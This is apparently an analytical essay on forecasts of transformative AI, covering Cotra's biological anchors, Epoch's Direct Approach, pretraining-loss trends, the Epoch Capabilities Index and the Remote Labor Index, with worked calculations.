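Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043. But Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence, so the rerun doesn't directly give a date for AI that could speed up world growth tenfold. Coefficient Giving's page on the work describes artificial general intelligence as AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

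Companies rarely disclose the size of their largest training runs, so placing the runs of 2026 on Cotra's scale takes some estimation. GATE's figure for the start of 2025 was 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Two years of growth at 3.6 times a year brings that to about 6.5 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. Converting to the methods of 2020 means multiplying by six years of algorithmic progress at three times a year:

6.5 × 10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP

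That is about 50 times the lifetime median, 1/20 of the short-horizon median and less than 1/50,000 of the medium-horizon median. If effective compute kept growing at 10.7 times a year, the largest run would reach the short-horizon median in early 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2031. If algorithmic progress is as slow as Cotra assumed, the same run counts for only 3 × 10^27 FLOP, below every median in the table. The conversion also assumes that efficiency gains on today's tasks would carry over to training a transformative model, which Cotra doubted.

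Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because existing systems can do tasks that take people hours and the world hasn't been transformed.

The anchor probably isn't ruled out. How long a task a system can do is different from how long it waits for feedback during training, and a model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback may still learn to do long tasks. Also, by the estimate above, nobody has yet used as much training compute as the short-horizon median.

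### Critics of the biological analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He distrusted the anchors and expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant before anyone reached the required amount of computation. He also argued that if current methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better methods first.

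Alexander replied that no such shift has happened and that progress has mostly followed the measured trends, though he conceded that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect earlier dates. One counterargument is that "test-time compute", which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since it improved AI without a matching increase in training. But long reasoning soon becomes expensive, and its effect may be small on a scale that covers many orders of magnitude.

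Alexander also defended the strange anchors by arguing that the extremes cancel out. He wrote that keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the forecast. This shows that the extreme anchors did little harm, but not that they added information. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, and the total computation done by nematodes may have nothing to do with how much an engineer needs.

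The Chinchilla study (2022) exposed another weakness. It found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's parameters, not with their 0.8th power as Cotra had assumed. This raises the computation required in her framework, which bases the model's size on the brain. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) found this odd, since a better way to train models ought to bring the date closer. Their objection is reasonable, because a smaller model trained on more data might do the same work, and the brain's size would then be a poor guide to the size of model needed.

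The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that the elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper, as Moore's law predicts. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one held for long enough. But Nostalgebraist had also briefly mentioned how little research lay behind the algorithmic forecast, and that turned out to be the serious mistake.

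A sensitivity test could have revealed it. In his 2022 review, Alexander tried faster algorithmic progress, but at the same time he slowed the fall in prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. Some of these changes offset one another, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the forecast look more robust than it was. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

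In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His defense is reasonable if one takes the forecast to mean that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century. It gives weaker support for using the 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 to set priorities.

### How much the definition matters

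Cotra's formula does not include the tenfold acceleration in growth. Someone who lowered the threshold to fivefold could keep every anchor, weight and trend, and would get the same year. In a footnote to its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. GATE's default requirement for automating every task also comes from Bio Anchors, which supports that suspicion.

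The growth threshold can still matter indirectly, by shaping what kind of system the forecaster imagines would meet it. In 2020, Cotra reasoned that a model able to double the economy within about four years would have to automate a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up research. That led her to imagine a virtual worker that learns efficiently, an ability that might require long-horizon training.

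Her 2022 update moved the median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. If training an AI scientist would take the field ten years, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

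Her next reason, which followed largely from the same change, was that short horizons now seemed more plausible. She had seen little evidence that human-like learning was taking less compute to train, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models.

New evidence and corrections also contributed to the shift. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and AI systems had beaten some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the long-run pace of 2.5 times a year, that correction equals about two and a half years of growth. She didn't divide the ten-year shift among her reasons, but she ranked the lower bar as more important than any single piece of evidence. The forecasts for 2050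 and 2040 are therefore partly about different systems, though both systems are called transformative AI.

The rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved most wrong, hardly figured in Cotra's revision. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that none of her changes simply raised this rate. One reader of the update had asked about that, citing newer data in which efficiency doubled every year.

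A more recent forecast from the AI Futures Project also uses a required amount of effective compute, but doesn't base it on biology. The requirement is based instead on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The forecast also has a much narrower target, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

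## Epoch AI's tests: indistinguishable text and benchmark scores

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the computation needed for transformative AI without using the human brain as a reference. It starts from a test of whether an expert judge can tell a model's writing from a human expert's when the text is as long as a scientific paper. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) showed how to turn that test into a number of FLOP.

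Epoch AI keeps Open Philanthropy's comparison with the industrial revolution, asking whether AI would bring a change of that size if it were widely used. It considers scientific research a strong candidate for a task whose automation would do so.

The method assumes that a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell them apart. Barnett and Besiroglu's example is a chess program that a grandmaster can only recognize as a program after 250 moves. Most games end well before then, so the program must play at about grandmaster strength. But a program can also be excellent at Go while playing moves that no human would. Similarly, a model might be able to do research long before it could pass for a human researcher, which makes the result an upper bound. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) adds that this bound is conditional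 on existing trends in language models continuing.

### From a judge to a number of FLOP

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions mean lower loss. The Chinchilla study found that loss follows a scaling law:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the Direct Approach treats it as the unpredictability of human writing itself. Epoch's central values are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and if a developer divides a budget of C FLOP between N and D in the best way, the law reduces to

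L − E ≈ 716 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

This excess loss equals the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge for telling the model from a human. The judge knows exactly how likely the model and a human each are to write any given token. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops once 90% sure, when the odds reach 9 to 1. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. The judge is wrong one time in ten, so the average evidence in favor of the truth is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76. Dividing 1.76 by the excess loss gives the number of tokens the judge needs on average.

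Human judges miss most of the clues that distinguish a model's text from a person's, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens an ideal judge would need by a slowdown factor. The median estimate of this factor in a poll of Epoch's staff was 53. The same staff guessed how many tokens of human-like text a model would have to produce, and their 80% range ran from 2,000 to 222,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

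If a human judge needs 20,000 tokens, near the middle of that range, to recognize a model's writing, the ideal judge needs 20,000/53, or about 377. The excess loss must then be 1.76/377, or 0.0047, which requires about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. For comparison, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest training run when Epoch built its forecast, has an excess loss of 0.14. The human judge would recognize its writing after about 680 tokens, or 500 words.

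Because the exponent 0.154 is small, doubling the length of the text takes about 90 times as much computation. Epoch's range of lengths alone changes the estimate from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Bio Anchors for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own range is about as wide once uncertainty about the slowdown factor is included. They have a good answer, which is that experiments could narrow it. Volunteers could reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and their results would replace the Epoch staff's guess about the slowdown factor.

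The method gives an upper bound, so Epoch moves its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping 5/7 of the distance in orders of magnitude. In the example, 10^34.5 becomes 10^31.8, or about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. This correction reduces the requirement by a factor of about 500 and relies on Epoch's judgment that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

One weakness is that E may overstate how unpredictable human writing is. The scaling law only gives the loss that one type of model approaches on one collection of internet text. If E were too high by just 0.01, the human judge would recognize the model within about 9,300 tokens, however large the training run.

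### Two forecasts from Epoch

Epoch's model combined these requirements with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. It gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch warned that these figures were not the researchers' considered view of when transformative AI would arrive.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay by Barnett from the same year, gives much later dates. Barnett put the chance of transformative AI at 18% by 2030 and 47% by 2043, with a median of 2045. He allowed for regulation, war and slow progress in robotics, which the model leaves out.

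The two forecasts are also about different events. In the model, transformative AI arrives once somebody has enough effective compute to train it. Barnett's essay forecasts the first year in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or fewer than one billion humans remain alive. He included energy in case economic statistics missed the change, and population in case AI caused a disaster instead of a boom. These conditions are easy to check, but none requires AI to be the cause, so a pandemic that killed enough people would meet the population condition.

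Barnett also explained why having the software might not be enough. He estimated that all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could perform about 10^22 FLOP per second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second, those chips could run 10 million human-equivalent workers. The human workforce is around 3 billion, so matching it would still require building factories to make more chips.

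More recent data roughly support the model's date for the computation. If the largest training run of 2026 uses 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as estimated earlier, and algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2023, that run is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 methods. Effective compute would reach the example's 6 × 10^31 FLOP in 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate of 10.7 times a year.

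### Would convincing papers speed up growth?

The assumption about competence is most convincing when a reader can check the work from the text alone, as with a mathematical proof. But a biology paper reports what happened in a laboratory. A model could learn to write like a biologist without discovering anything about cells, by inventing plausible measurements that no judge would catch by reading.

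A model that imitates research papers would also tend to match the typical paper, and most papers change very little. A huge supply of ordinary research could still have a large effect if it were cheap, and Epoch specifies that automation must be cheap to speed up growth significantly. Whether it would be enough depends on how much growth is limited by ideas and how much by experiments, factories and approvals, the bottleneck problem that GATE tries to model.

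AI has now produced groundbreaking results in mathematics with far less computation than the worked example requires. This fits Barnett and Besiroglu's claim that passing for human is harder than being competent, though mathematics is only a partial test. The world economy is still growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so new knowledge in one field isn't enough to bring about growth that fast.

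### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published real figures for pretraining loss, the quantity at the center of the Direct Approach, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper proposes that AI companies use this loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though it has tracked practical performance surprisingly well.

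According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68–0.70, but it didn't tie the phrase to any amount of economic or social change, so this range doesn't supply the missing threshold. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

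The date for that range depends heavily on which trend one extends. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR, where Cotra now works. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take five or six months at the new pace and around three years at the old one.

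The new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the curve should flatten. But Pachocki thinks many rapid advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how it was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text from its own code.

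A bigger problem is that the curve leaves out a lot of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

This was the main objection from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his comparison of loss with a capability score that Anthropic uses:

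| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability score. Kaplan also objected that developers could change their figures by adjusting the training data or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. Companies measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the loss values.

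### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. It also solves the problem that no single benchmark is useful for long. Early models score near zero on hard tests, later models get nearly everything right on easy tests, and few models have taken both kinds.

Epoch's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, with a slope a for how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

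score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the ability and difficulty values that best match all the known scores.

To see how overlap makes this work, suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and that one model scores 73% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. The natural logarithms of its odds are about 1 and −2, a gap of 3, so the difficulties differ by 3/0.1, or 30 points. If the easier test has a difficulty of 120, the harder one has a difficulty of 150 and the model's ability is 130. If a second model takes only the harder test and scores 50%, its ability is 150, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easier test.

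In November 2026, Epoch reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, its article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year earlier. The rise of about 20 points in a year is faster than the trend of about 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024.

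Epoch also found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time reasoning models appeared. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, but these measures rely on similar kinds of tests, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argued that the speed-up had happened separately at each company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The two companies may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning at different times, in which case it would be a mistake to expect progress to keep accelerating.

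The index also measures improvement that loss misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best public models overall. The result changed little with the kind of text he used to measure loss, which partly answers the worry about OpenAI's reliance on code.

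No value of the ECI marks transformative AI. Epoch chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and adding 50 points to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all predicted benchmark scores unchanged. A forecaster can extend the trend to predict an ECI of 200 in late 2028, but that only predicts how well a model will do on tests. Estimating what 200 means for the economy would require data linking the ECI to growth, and no model has yet raised world growth enough to produce such data.

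The scale also becomes less informative at the top. On the harder benchmark in the example, a model with an ability of 200 would score 99.3% and one with 210 would score 99.8%. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide that difference. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but people tend to design those to test what current models get wrong, so the choice of tests partly determines how fast progress appears to be.

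### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models are only five points apart on the ECI, so a small difference on the ECI can correspond to a twofold difference on the Remote Labor Index.

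This is much closer to Karnofsky's jobs test than exam questions are, and the increase in 13 months is remarkable. But completing 41% of these projects is not the same as doing 41% of the world's work, and an AI that completed all of them could still fail Karnofsky's test. Freelance projects come with written instructions and produce something a stranger can judge. Running a team or calming an angry customer doesn't fit that format, and most of the world's labor has a physical part, as Barnett noted.

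Karnofsky also required AI to cost about as much as an employee. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that discussions of AI performance often ignore cost, which matters a great deal for real-world impact. It recommends that evaluators publish what their tests cost to run.

A score also depends on what counts as success. METR measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalyzed older coding results and found that this length fell from 50 minutes to 8 when the code had to be good enough to merge into a real project.

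Even a fair score can overstate how much work an AI saves, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose checking a project takes a fifth as long as doing it. An employer who gives every project to an AI with a 41.3% success rate, checks the results and has staff redo the failures saves about 21% of the work. The score could also understate the AI's usefulness, since a failed project may need only an hour of repairs. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring how output and staff time change in companies that use these systems.
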